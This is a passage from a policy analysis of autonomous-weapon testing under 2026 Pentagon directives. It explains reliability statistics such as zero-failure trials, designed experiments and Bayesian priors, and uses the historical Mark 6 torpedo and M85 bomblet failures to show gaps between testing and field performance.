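In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg story republished in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva. That deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether a revised directive exists, so the 2023 version may no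 longer be current.

The pressure for change also shows in military doctrine. The same Bloomberg story, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing the change. The principles state that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They also state that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but they do not provide any.

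Revising the Pentagon's definitions could by itself change which weapons need senior approval. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, amid disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. If the definition of a specific target group were widened to include "the armoured vehicles in this valley", the example munition could be reclassified as semi-autonomous without any change to its recogniser.

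Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued, in a public dispute with the Pentagon, that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the models available for any lawful use. In June, answering questions about the new doctrine, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

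That assurance describes how the Pentagon says it uses AI now, so it does not answer Anthropic's objection, which was about what its models could safely do without a person. The directive offers a way to settle that safety question by testing a particular weapon in realistic conditions. A general language model's record in offices or laboratories would be poor evidence either way about how it would perform as part of a munition.

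Allied rules cover military AI in general, not only autonomous weapons. Britain's JSP 936, for example, is a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI across defence. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI call for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. The Pentagon had adopted nearly the same wording in 2020. Neither set of principles gives an acceptable error rate, so national officials must choose one.

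### Less oversight, and an audit of the testing rules

The Pentagon was reducing oversight of tests while it prepared to use more autonomy. According to GAO, the secretary of defense issued a memorandum in May 2025 ordering the operational test office to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by statute.

The office keeps its duties under the U.S. Code, including approval of operational test plans for major programmes. Under Directive 3000.09, it is also supposed to oversee realistic test standards for autonomous weapons, set standards for collecting data after fielding, and help identify changes in the operating environment that call for more tests. Because these additional duties come from a departmental directive, they may be easier to cut than those set by law. Even if they survive, the office will have fewer people to carry them out.

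In November 2025 the secretary issued a second memorandum, which reorganised weapons buying as a "warfighting acquisition system" meant to field urgently needed weapons faster. It called for modern test infrastructure, a more adaptable approach to testing, less oversight and simpler test requirements. Better test ranges could produce more evidence about a learned system, but the effect of reduced oversight on that evidence depends on what the overseers were doing before.

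GAO published its audit the following month, after more than two years of work. The auditors compared the Pentagon's and the services' testing policies with practices they had previously found at leading companies. They visited three test organisations, interviewed officials and examined documents from eight weapon programmes. They concentrated on binding policies because programmes may ignore guidance.

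The companies involved testers early, tested repeatedly during development, collected users' opinions throughout, and used digital twins (computer models of real systems) and digital threads (connected records of a system's design data). Pentagon policy included some of these practices for the urgent and software pathways but largely omitted them for major capability acquisition and the middle tier, where most of the money goes. The services' own policies generally included no more of these practices, and neither did the key documents of the programmes GAO examined.

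GAO made 13 recommendations to the secretary of defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Most amount to writing those practices into policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The auditors sent the Pentagon a draft months before the November memorandum appeared, so they did not assess whether the memorandum's changes would solve the problems they had found.

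GAO's audit mainly examined how testing could help the Pentagon deliver weapons sooner, and did not measure how often testing detects a recogniser that fails in new surroundings. But its advice to involve testers early would be especially useful for learned systems. A tester who helps write the acquisition strategy can get farmland into the example munition's training images, rather than showing only after training that the munition fails over farmland.

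### Where the AI guidance is written down

A programme office can follow the main software rules and still miss the advice on testing AI. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) looked for such gaps by working through two hypothetical programmes on the software pathway. One was an AI system that combined camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and the other was conventional software that planned fuel-efficient flights. Comparing them helped separate problems specific to AI from gaps that would affect any software.

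The assessment covered data, testing, cybersecurity, management after release, and human oversight. For each area, it rated whether official documents gave a programme office explicit instructions, partial ones or none. For the targeting system, the instructions were explicit on testing and partial in the other four areas.

The explicit rating depends on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The core instructions require a test strategy and encourage automated, repeated testing. They provide less detail on how to set pass criteria for a system whose results vary, or how to map its operating envelope, the set of conditions in which it is claimed to perform as required. The supplement covers both. Lugo and Davis warn that an office that overlooks the supplement may fall back on tests designed for software that behaves the same way every time.

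For the example munition, such an office might test the recogniser on the same set of desert images after every update. This is a good way to find out whether the update has broken something, but it would not show how well the recogniser works over farmland, and a long series of passes might make the office overconfident.

The partial rating for cybersecurity also matters to accident investigators, because the core documents do not clearly require a programme to record which data, model version and settings went into each release. Without that record, investigators might be unable to tell whether a munition struck a barn because of ordinary training data, data an enemy had tampered with, or a later software change.

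One author, who had worked in defence acquisition, assigned all of these ratings, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed. The study examined written rules for an invented system with a human in the loop, and its authors say the results may apply less well to autonomous systems. The study does show that good advice exists, but in a document that a hurried programme office could miss.

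### The counter-drone memorandum

The new emphasis on speed is clearest in weapons used against drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to get these weapons to US bases and critical infrastructure sooner. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memorandum requires approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk. A Pentagon task force, JIATF-401, will store technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for the services to share.

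According to the Pentagon announcement *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, lawyers should generally complete a required weapons review within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and share the finished review with other parts of the department. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) After one safety review of a weapon, a service may not conduct another covering "the same system, configuration and use case" unless a material change has introduced a new risk. Officials are to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk.

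The trade site ExecutiveGov also reports that officials must use existing clearances and test results to speed up approvals for commanders facing the same threat. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the changes mostly concern which lawyers handle the paperwork. The services now send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser to the Pentagon's general counsel, rather than to a deputy general counsel named in the first version. The new copy also omits a line saying that this deputy would help coordinate "a fielding review". It is unclear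 whether that removes a review or only the deputy's part in one.

Ten days may be plenty for a lawyer to read a complete file, but it is too short to order new trials in another climate, run them and study the results. The ten days start when she has the necessary information, so the deadline does little harm if she can insist on results from places like the one where the weapon will operate. But if desert results alone count as a complete file, she must approve or refuse the weapon within ten days, even if its most important trials never took place.

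### What counts as the same use case

The rule against repeating safety reviews makes sense for much of a weapon's hardware. If one service has shown that a gun does not explode when fired, another gains little by proving it again. But whether a learned system is safe may depend on its surroundings, and the published summaries do not define "use case".

Imagine a gun that uses a learned recogniser to tell small drones from birds and fires at the drones under an operator's supervision. A desert base tests it and finds that it mistakes one bird in 1,000 for a drone. With 20 birds passing each day, the expected number of false alarms is

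20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a day,

or one in 50 days. The operator can easily check each one. A coastal base then acquires the same gun in the same configuration for the same task. About 2,000 birds pass it each day, so even if the recogniser performs just as well there, the expected number is

2,000 × 0.001 = 2 a day.

If gulls look more like drones than desert birds do, and the error rate rises to five in 1,000, the coastal base can expect ten false alarms a day. (All these figures are invented.) Only this last increase, from two a day to ten, involves distribution shift. The earlier increase, from one false alarm in 50 days to two a day, comes entirely from there being more birds.

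The two bases share a use case if the term means "defending a base against small drones", but not if it also includes what the recogniser will see. The exception for a material change that creates a new risk could cover the move to the coast, but an official could read it as covering only changes to the gun.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is clearer about autonomous weapons that need senior review. A substantially different operating environment can by itself take a modified weapon outside its earlier approval. But this gun would probably not need that review, because an operator supervises it and it defends a base against objects. The directive still requires the service that owns the gun to watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing, so the service itself would have to notice the gulls.

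The coastal base could check the system without repeating every test. It could accept the earlier results for the gun's mechanics, disconnect the trigger, and run the recogniser outdoors for a week. At two false alarms a day, the base would record about 14, which would be enough to show that something was different. A week with few or no false alarms would be weaker evidence, since birds migrate and weather changes, but the base would still learn more about its own sky from that week than from the desert trial.

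The Department of War may soon share its test data on counter-drone systems with police and other agencies that work in quite different surroundings. It is developing a marketplace where they could see the data. Those data would be more useful to a police force than a sales brochure, but the force should be careful about applying results from tests over open country to a crowded stadium.

### Speed and independent testing

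One argument for faster approval is that the old process was slow. GAO found that the expected average time to deliver a first usable capability was about 12 years across 79 major weapon programmes, compared with about ten years across 82 programmes in 2019. Drones change much faster. Vincent's November article describes a surge in unauthorised drone flights over US bases, some reportedly by coordinated swarms.

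People can die for lack of a weapon, and an approval process that considers only the dangers of using one will overlook those deaths. The head of JIATF-401, quoted in the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*, said, "I want to think about the risk of inaction." For a base under attack, a fair review would compare an imperfect counter-drone gun with whatever the soldiers would use without it.

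The argument for independent testers is that people who want a weapon approved should not be the only ones choosing its test conditions. Unlike a cracked gun barrel, which may show up wherever the gun is fired, a target recogniser's failures can stay hidden until someone tests it in an environment where it fails. An outsider has more reason to suggest that environment than an engineer with a deadline. With fewer independent testers, more of these failures will probably first appear in combat.

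An operator supervising the coastal gun could still approve some of its mistakes because of automation bias, especially with ten false alarms a day and only seconds to check each one.

People also disagree about how much independent testing delays weapons programmes. Programme officials often blame delays on problems found in tests, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) thinks those problems frequently show that the original schedule and budget were unrealistic. If so, cutting the tests would deliver the weapon sooner but leave its faults in place.

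Separating the causes of delay resolves part of the disagreement. When a counter-drone gun waits months for a radio frequency or permission to connect to a network, nobody learns anything about how it responds to gulls, so shortening those delays has almost no downside. Trials in unfamiliar surroundings also take time, but they give the approving official information that would not otherwise be available. The September memorandum treats both kinds of delay as operational risks.

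The memorandum may also make it easier to approve the gun than to refuse it when the official has no evidence that it works or fails near the coast. If she refuses it because nobody has tried it there, she must explain the refusal in writing to a task force whose job is to speed things up. The published summaries mention no similar explanation for an approval based on desert results. Buchan would instead have the gun's supporters show that it works on the coast.

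Demand for these decisions is likely to grow. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The operational test office may soon have many more autonomous weapons to examine with a smaller staff.

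## How many trials show that a weapon is reliable

When a manufacturer claims that a weapon is "90% reliable", the figure usually comes from counting successes in a series of trials. A count from a few trials is weak evidence. Collins (2010), in the US Army Research Laboratory report *Binomial Distribution*, uses the example of a hypothetical experiment with three successes in six trials. The best single estimate of the success rate is 50%, but at 90% confidence the true rate could lie between 15% and 85%.

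### Trials without a failure

The simplest way to demonstrate reliability is to fix the number of trials in advance and require the weapon to succeed in all of them. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A weapon whose true reliability is below the required level R therefore has a probability below Rⁿ of passing. Testers choose n so that

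Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C,

where C is the confidence they want. Taking logarithms, and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

rounded up to a whole number. For a reliability of 0.90 at 80% confidence, this is

ln(0.20) / ln(0.90) = −1.609 / −0.1054 = 15.3, so 16 trials.

| Reliability to show | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
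| 0.80 | 90% | 11 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 16 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 29 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 299 |

If a weapon never fails in testing, the number of trials needed to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below a given limit is roughly three divided by that limit. A lawyer would therefore need about 300 flights without a wrong strike to show that the example munition strikes the wrong object in fewer than 1% of its flights, and about 3,000 to show that it does so in fewer than one in 1,000.

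An 80% confidence level means that a weapon whose true reliability is below 0.90 has less than a 20% chance of getting through 16 trials without a failure. It does not mean that a weapon which has passed is 80% likely to have a reliability of at least 0.90, because that also depends on how many of the weapons submitted by manufacturers are unreliable.

Reliability is also easy to confuse with confidence. Collins's summary gives 29 trials without a failure as enough to show 95% reliability at 90% confidence, but that takes 45. His worked example correctly gives 29 for 90% reliability at 95% confidence.

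### Good weapons that fail the test

A test that is hard for bad weapons to pass can be hard for good ones too. A weapon with a true reliability of 0.95 is better than the 0.90 requirement, but its chance of completing 16 trials without a failure is only

0.95¹⁶ = 0.44.

A weapon that should pass would fail the test 56% of the time. The test's power, meaning the chance that it detects what it is meant to detect, is therefore 44%.

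Allowing a few failures makes a sound weapon more likely to pass, but it takes more trials. With 29 trials and one permitted failure, testers can still claim a reliability of 0.90 at 80% confidence, and the better weapon passes 57% of the time. With 78 trials and up to five failures, it passes about 80% of the time. A programme office that budgets for 16 trials saves money on testing but runs a good chance of rejecting a sound weapon.

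An office whose weapon fails the test may be tempted to repeat it. A weapon with a true reliability of 0.90 has about a 19% chance of passing all 16 trials. If the office runs the whole test up to three times and reports only the pass, that chance rises to 46%, but the office would still claim 80% confidence. An official should therefore ask how many times the office ran the test.

A test can have too few trials to show that a weapon is reliable enough, even if every trial succeeds. Collins shows that establishing a failure rate below 3% at 99% confidence takes at least 152 trials, so a test of 100 cannot do it. Planners can check this before testing begins. DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires them to state each test's sample size and, where appropriate, its power and confidence.

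### How many shots real programmes fire

Missile programmes often fire far fewer live shots than the formula requires. In the initial operational test of the US Army's Precision Strike Missile, soldiers launched four missiles at targets 200 km away. Ames (2025), in *Soldiers Complete Successful Flight Test Series of the U.S. Army’s Precision Strike*, reports that the missiles met all their objectives for range, trajectory, accuracy and height of burst. By Collins's tables, four successes in four trials support a reliability of only 0.47 at 95% confidence, or 0.67 at 80%.

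According to *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)*, by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Army also held a limited user test in December 2024 and completed the last eight events of its production qualification tests between November 2024 and April 2025. The findings are classified. If each of those eight events had been one successful launch, the total of 12 would support a reliability of 0.78 at 95% confidence.

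Live shots are scarce because they can be hard to arrange, as they were for the Navy's AARGM-ER, a long-range anti-radiation missile. DOT&E counts four attempted shots in the missile's integrated tests. Some required an Air Force range in Nevada, a Navy range in California and the aviation authorities to cooperate so that a missile could fly from one range to targets in the other. FlightGlobal reports that only one of three tests in fiscal year 2025 succeeded. With one success in three, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.01 to 0.91, which is too wide to show whether the missile is reliable.

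Other programmes run similar numbers of trials. After reliability failures in one component of its extended-range guided rocket, the Army planned three more qualification shots and two missions with several rockets each, according to DOT&E. A new version of the Javelin anti-tank missile failed one flight test in fiscal year 2022, and DOT&E's *Javelin Antitank Missile System* says that engineers would still be verifying the corrections in fiscal year 2026.

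The Javelin case also shows the limits of counting passes and failures. Engineers can learn a great deal from one failure if they find its cause, and each shot provides measurements as well as a pass or fail result. Four missiles that land within a metre of the aim point are better evidence of reliability than four that only just land close enough. Engineers can also test fuzes and motors on the ground.

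For a learned recogniser, deciding where to run trials may be harder than running enough of them, because not every trial needs a live shot. Testers could disable the example munition's dive and fly it past hundreds of vehicles without using up a single copy, so 59 or even 299 trials could be fairly cheap.

### What has to stay the same

The zero-failure formula is valid only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same throughout, and each operating condition is as common in the trials as it is in use.

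Suppose testers fly the example munition 16 times past the same parked tank on one sunny afternoon. The camera records nearly the same image each time and every copy of the munition carries the same recogniser, so the flights are not independent trials of it. In the extreme case, they amount to a single trial, and one trial without a failure supports a reliability of 0.90 at only 10% confidence. The same flights may still be good evidence about the motor, because its faults differ from copy to copy.

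If engineers correct a software fault after the tenth flight, the testers would, on a strict reading, have to restart the count. In practice, they judge whether the earlier results still hold, which is easier when a bolt has been replaced than when the recogniser has been retrained. DOT&E faced this problem in cyber testing of the AARGM-ER, where it said that several software changes since an April 2024 assessment might require another assessment.

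A single reliability figure is an average over conditions, so it depends on the proportion of trials run in each one. The US test manual requires planners to consult a mission profile, which sets out how often a system is expected to operate in each mode during its life. Testers can run trials in the same proportions, but the profile is a forecast, and actual use in a war may differ from it.

### One munition in two mixes

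The table below gives invented success rates for the example munition. A success is a flight in which the munition finds and hits an armoured vehicle. Failures include flights in which it finds nothing or dives on a harvester. A lawyer would want separate figures for these two kinds of failure, because only the second endangers the farmer.

| Surroundings | Success rate | Share of test flights | Share of flights in a winter deployment |
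|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.98 | 70% | 10% |
| Towns | 0.95 | 10% | 20% |
| Forest | 0.90 | 10% | 20% |
| Snow | 0.50 | 10% | 50% |

The expected success rate in the tests is

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.921.

In the winter deployment, it is

0.1 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.718.

Only the mix has changed, as with the earlier averages for desert and farmland. A report that the munition is "92% reliable" would accurately describe the test programme, but a commander in the snow would see more than three times as many failures as she expected.

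A zero-failure test is just as sensitive to location. The munition would pass 72% of the time if testers flew all 16 trials in the desert, but only about once in 65,000 times if they flew them all in the snow.

Reporting each environment separately avoids hiding the results over snow in an average, but each result then rests on fewer flights. A programme of 100 flights in the test mix includes only ten over snow. If five of those succeed, the confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, so the ten flights cannot distinguish a munition that usually fails in snow from one that works four times in five. Collins describes the usual way to calculate this interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower end is the success rate at which five or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which five or fewer would have the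 same chance.

### More flights in the same mix

More trials reduce the error due to chance, but most of the error here comes from the choice of conditions. If testers keep the original proportions, the overall figure would settle closer to 0.921, and after 1,000 flights its 95% interval would run from about 0.90 to 0.94. The success rate in the winter deployment, 0.718, would still be far below that range.

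The extra flights include more flights in snow. With 100 snow flights, half of them successful, the interval for the success rate in snow narrows to about 0.40 to 0.60. But the testers would also have flown 630 more desert flights, which would mostly confirm what they already knew.

Testers could instead estimate the winter success rate by weighting each environment's result by its expected share of the winter deployment. With the original 100 flights, the margin of error would be roughly 16 percentage points either way, nearly all of it because only ten flights were in snow. Dividing the same number of flights equally, with 25 in each environment, would reduce the margin to about 10 points, and dividing them according to the expected winter shares would reduce it to about 8.

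Recalculating the average is a good remedy for a known change in the mix of environments, but only if they are all in the table. If the army later sends the munition to a coast, where it has not been tested, there is no coastal result to weight. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on how the US Air Force tests AI, calls it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data.

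### Varying conditions on purpose

Testers learn more from a limited number of flights by running a designed experiment. They choose the conditions that might matter, called factors, and set each to planned values, called levels, instead of accepting whatever conditions occur on the test day. DoD's test manual calls for planners to describe these factors and levels. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also supports designed experiments as a way to learn the most from scarce test resources.

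Suppose the testers vary two factors, the ground and the light, and fly 20 trials in each of the four combinations. The true success rates, again invented, are:

| | Overcast | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Snow | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If half the snow flights take place in low sun, the average success rate over snow is 0.50, as in the earlier table. If the testers had started from overcast desert and changed one factor at a time, they would have found that snow cut the success rate to 0.80 and that low sun made no difference. They would reasonably have expected about 0.80 for snow in low sun, but the rate there is 0.20. The effect of low sun depends on the ground, which statisticians call an interaction, and testers can only detect it by trying the two conditions together.

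The design also needs fewer flights than two separate tests would, because each flight counts in both comparisons. Testers can compare the 40 flights over desert with the 40 over snow, then use the same 80 flights to compare the 40 under cloud with the 40 in low sun. They should randomise the order of flights where they can. If they fly every desert trial first, the operators will have had more practice by the time they reach the snow, which may account for some of the difference between the two.

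Comparisons between versions of a weapon work in a similar way. According to DOT&E, the Army compared a new lightweight launch unit for the Javelin with the older unit in fiscal year 2023, using missiles from the current inventory with both. Because the missiles were the same, a difference in results is more likely to come from the launch unit.

The smaller the difference in reliability between two environments, the more flights it takes to detect. About 15 flights in each environment give a good chance of detecting a fall from 0.98 to 0.50. Detecting a fall from 0.98 to 0.90 takes well over 100 in each, even though the weapon fails five times as often. An experiment that finds "no significant difference" between desert and forest may have had too few flights to detect one.

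The raw success rate from a designed experiment does not describe any deployment, because testers choose the share of trials in each environment. With equal numbers of flights in desert, towns, forest and snow, the example munition would have an average success rate of 0.83, which is wrong for both the test mix and the winter mix. Evaluators still have to weight the result from each environment by how much the weapon is expected to be used there.

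The main assumption is that the testers chose the right factors, which is much harder for the recogniser than for a fuze. (Even a list of known factors soon produces more combinations than anyone can fly.)

### Fitting a formula across conditions

Regression lets testers use results from one condition to improve estimates for others. For pass or fail results, the usual form is logistic regression. If p is the probability of success and x is the share of the ground under snow, a simple version is

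ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values of a and b that best fit the results, and analysts can add terms for light, range, camouflage, and interactions between them. Because all the flights contribute to one model, testers do not need a large sample at every level of snow.

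The added assumption is that performance follows the chosen formula. Suppose the munition succeeds in 98% of flights over bare ground and 95% of flights with 30% snow cover. The fitted formula has a = 3.89 and b = −3.16, and it predicts a 68% success rate under full snow. If the true rate there is 50%, the prediction is 18 percentage points too high, and the munition would fail about 1.5 times as often as predicted.

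The formula can also be wrong between two tested conditions. The recogniser's performance might hold steady until snow covers the outline of a tank's tracks and then drop suddenly. A smooth curve fitted to flights on either side of the drop would miss it. Testers can leave some flights at intermediate levels of snow out of the fit and compare their results with the formula's predictions. A poor match would show that the formula is wrong, although a good match at a few points would not prove it right everywhere.

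### Counting earlier tests

A programme that can fire only four operational shots has usually run many tests before them. In DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* of January 2025, the acting director called for methods that "reflect prior knowledge" and said that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately test complex AI. The test manual likewise tells planners to work out how much independent testing they need and how much data they can take from earlier tests, based partly on how closely the test environment resembled operations.

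Bayesian statistics provides a formal way to combine the phases. The analyst begins with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the reliability before the new trials. She then updates it with their results. If she starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability that the true value is at least R after n clean trials is

1 − Rⁿ⁺¹.

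Unlike a confidence level, this is a direct statement about the weapon, but it depends on the starting distribution.

If the example munition's fuze must be shown to have a 95% probability of being at least 0.95 reliable, it needs 58 trials without a failure. If developmental testers have already run 40 of these on the same design in relevant conditions, operational testers need only 18 more. An analyst who thinks the early trials were only half as informative could count them as 20 and ask for 38 more. For a fuze, reusing earlier trials this way can save many shots at little risk.

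The recogniser is different. Suppose developmental testers flew it 50 times over desert and had 49 successes, and operational testers then flew it ten times over snow and had five. The estimate for snow depends on how much weight the analyst gives the desert flights:

| Weight of each desert flight | Estimated success rate in snow |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.89 |
| One tenth | 0.64 |
| None | 0.50 |

Bayesian arithmetic handles all three correctly, but it cannot establish whether success over sand is evidence of success over snow. An analyst who combines the phases assumes that it is, at least to the degree her weighting implies.

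The prior can also determine the result before any testing. Suppose engineers confident in their design propose a prior equivalent to 18 clean trials, which gives an average reliability of 0.95. That prior implies an 86% probability that the reliability is at least 0.90. If the pass mark for that probability is 80%, the weapon would pass without a single launch. A sceptical official should ask for the result under several different priors, and should be wary if the weapon passes only under the engineers' prior.

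There is good reason to discount earlier tests, even successful ones, because they tend to take place in easier surroundings and so are likely to overstate how well the weapon will perform later. DOT&E's acting director writes that the conditions in operational tests "routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes".

Analysts can check whether the results of two phases agree before combining them. If the munition really succeeded 98% of the time in snow, the chance of five or fewer successes in ten would be less than one in a million, so the conflict in this example is obvious. But if a programme flew only two trials over snow, a munition with a true success rate of 50% there would succeed in both a quarter of the time, and the analyst would then see no reason to discount the desert flights.

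## Measured gaps between test results and field performance

Armed forces have several times fielded weapons that performed far worse in use than their trials suggested. The best-documented cases involve no machine learning, and investigators eventually learned much about what went wrong. Recognition systems that use machine learning have also shown large gaps, but there is less public evidence about them and the causes are less clear.

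### A torpedo exploder that depended on latitude

The US Navy wanted its Mark 6 exploder to set off a torpedo underneath a ship, where the blast could break the keel. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and the exploder fired when it sensed the change. It also had a firing pin for torpedoes that struck the hull.

The size of the magnetic change a ship causes varied with latitude, and so did the exploder's performance, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The Navy had tested the exploder off Newport, Rhode Island, where the earth's magnetic field points steeply downwards. Near the equator the field is almost horizontal, so the same ship disturbs it differently.

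The Navy's tests were unlikely to reveal this. According to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, the Navy tested the exploder twice before the war, both times in 1926. In one test a torpedo sank an old submarine, and the Naval Historical Center's *Magnetic Torpedo Exploder Test* calls this the only destructive test in 19 years of development. The Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* reports that it used practice warheads with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. The torpedoes passed under the target ships as intended, and the Navy judged these tests a success, although the tests had measured only the torpedoes' paths.

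In the Second World War, some torpedoes exploded too early and others hit ships without exploding. Finding out why took until 1943, partly because the Mark 14 torpedo had faults besides those in its exploder. It ran about ten feet deeper than set. When a torpedo passed under a ship without exploding, the crew could not tell whether it had run too deep or its magnetic sensor had failed.

In 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the south-west Pacific, established that the torpedoes ran deep by having crews fire them into nets. An earlier clue was that the older Mark 10 torpedo, which had no Mark 6 exploder, also ran deep, according to another Naval Submarine League article. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered crews to switch off the magnetic feature. The premature explosions stopped, which was good evidence that the feature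 had caused them.

The duds continued, and in July the submarine *Tinosa* fired eleven of them under nearly perfect conditions, according to Defense Media Network. Lockwood then had crews fire live torpedoes at an undersea cliff and recover the ones that failed to explode. The remaining fault was in the firing pin, which could jam when a torpedo hit a hull squarely. Finding the faults had taken three investigations, but each could examine one part of the torpedo more or less on its own.

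### Bomblets on a gravel range and in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet. An artillery shell opens in the air and scatters 49 of them, each with a fuze that should fire on impact. If the fuze fails, a self-destruct device should explode the bomblet a little later. Bomblets that still don't explode can kill a farmer long after the fighting ends, so governments deciding whether to keep such weapons wanted to know the dud rate. Ynetnews reported that the manufacturer claimed it was below 1%.

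King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared test results with what clearance teams found after the 2006 war in Lebanon.

| Where | Dud rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2006, all firings | 1.11% | 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets |
| Norway, 2006, most powerful charge | 1.47% | part of the same trial |
| Southern Iraq, 2003 | 4% to 8% | recollection of a bomb-disposal expert |
| Lebanon, 2006, three sites | at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% | clearance and survey |

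The Norwegian trial was very large by the standards of weapons testing. If the bomblets failed independently, the 95% confidence interval for the dud rate on that test range is about 0.9% to 1.3%. Sampling error in the trial therefore cannot explain a dud rate of 10% in Lebanon.

Measuring the rate in Lebanon was harder, because Israel had not released data on how many shells it fired or where. The researchers counted duds and looked for the physical signs that each strike leaves. At one site they found at least 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. At a dud rate of 1%, leaving 20 duds would have taken 2,000 bomblets, or about 40 shells, landing in that area, but the ground showed no sign of such a bombardment.

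The sample was not random. Clearance organisations reported sites because they had found unexploded bomblets there, so a strike without duds would have been missing. This inflates the rate, but probably not by enough. If the true rate were 1% and the bomblets failed independently, a shell of 49 would leave at least one dud 39% of the time. Counting only those shells would give an apparent rate of

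0.49 / 0.39 = 1.26 duds per shell, or about 2.6%.

The selection would have to favour the worst strikes much more strongly to raise the figure from 1% to 10%. King and colleagues also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered their figures. At one site three such shells accounted for 43 duds. The researchers did not claim an average for the whole of Lebanon. At another site a clearance organisation estimated a rate of only 1.5% to 3%, though it recommended a fuller search.

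One of the study's three authors worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which was campaigning for a ban on cluster munitions. But another was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and the test figures came from the Norwegian army's own stockpile.

The researchers examined the duds for causes. In some, the shell had crushed the fuze while pushing the bomblets out. In others, excessive spin had apparently broken parts, or a collision or nearby explosion had caused damage. The Norwegian trial supported the spin explanation, because more powerful propellant charges, which spin a shell faster, produced more duds. Norway's guns fired at up to 791 metres a second, but longer barrels of a kind that Israel also owns can reach 930. Nobody has worked out how much of the 10% each cause explains. Soft ground is an unlikely explanation, because the ground in Lebanon was mostly hard and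 the weather was good. King and colleagues expected worse results in mud or thick vegetation.

The trial also tested the self-destruct device much less than its size suggests. On hard gravel nearly every bomblet that had armed itself exploded on impact, so only 35 ever needed the device. It worked in 26 of them, or 74%, with a confidence interval from about 57% to 88%. Suppose that on soft ground the impact fuze failed in 20% of armed bomblets (an invented figure), while 1% of all bomblets still failed to arm. The dud rate would be about

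1% + 99% × 20% × 26% = 6.1%.

So a trial of 9,408 bomblets was, for this purpose, a trial of 35 devices.

British commanders in Iraq in 2003 had relied on an even lower dud rate, 0.74%. They fired 102,802 M85 bomblets, which at that rate would have left about 760 duds. If there were two to four duds per shell, as the expert remembered, the total was about 4,000 to 8,000. His memory is weak evidence because nobody recorded the clearance work systematically. The British defence ministry later averaged the 0.74% with a 2.3% result from a trial in Norway and quoted 1.9%, which hid the worse result, as any average over a mix of tests does.

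Some test figures for cluster munitions are less optimistic. Human Rights Watch gives a reported test failure rate of 5% to 23% for the M77, an older American bomblet. Its report *Flooding South Lebanon* cites clearance experts who put the failure rate for many of the bomblets Israel used at around 25%. That is close to the top of the M77's test range but far above the 1% expected of the M85.

### Patriot and friendly aircraft

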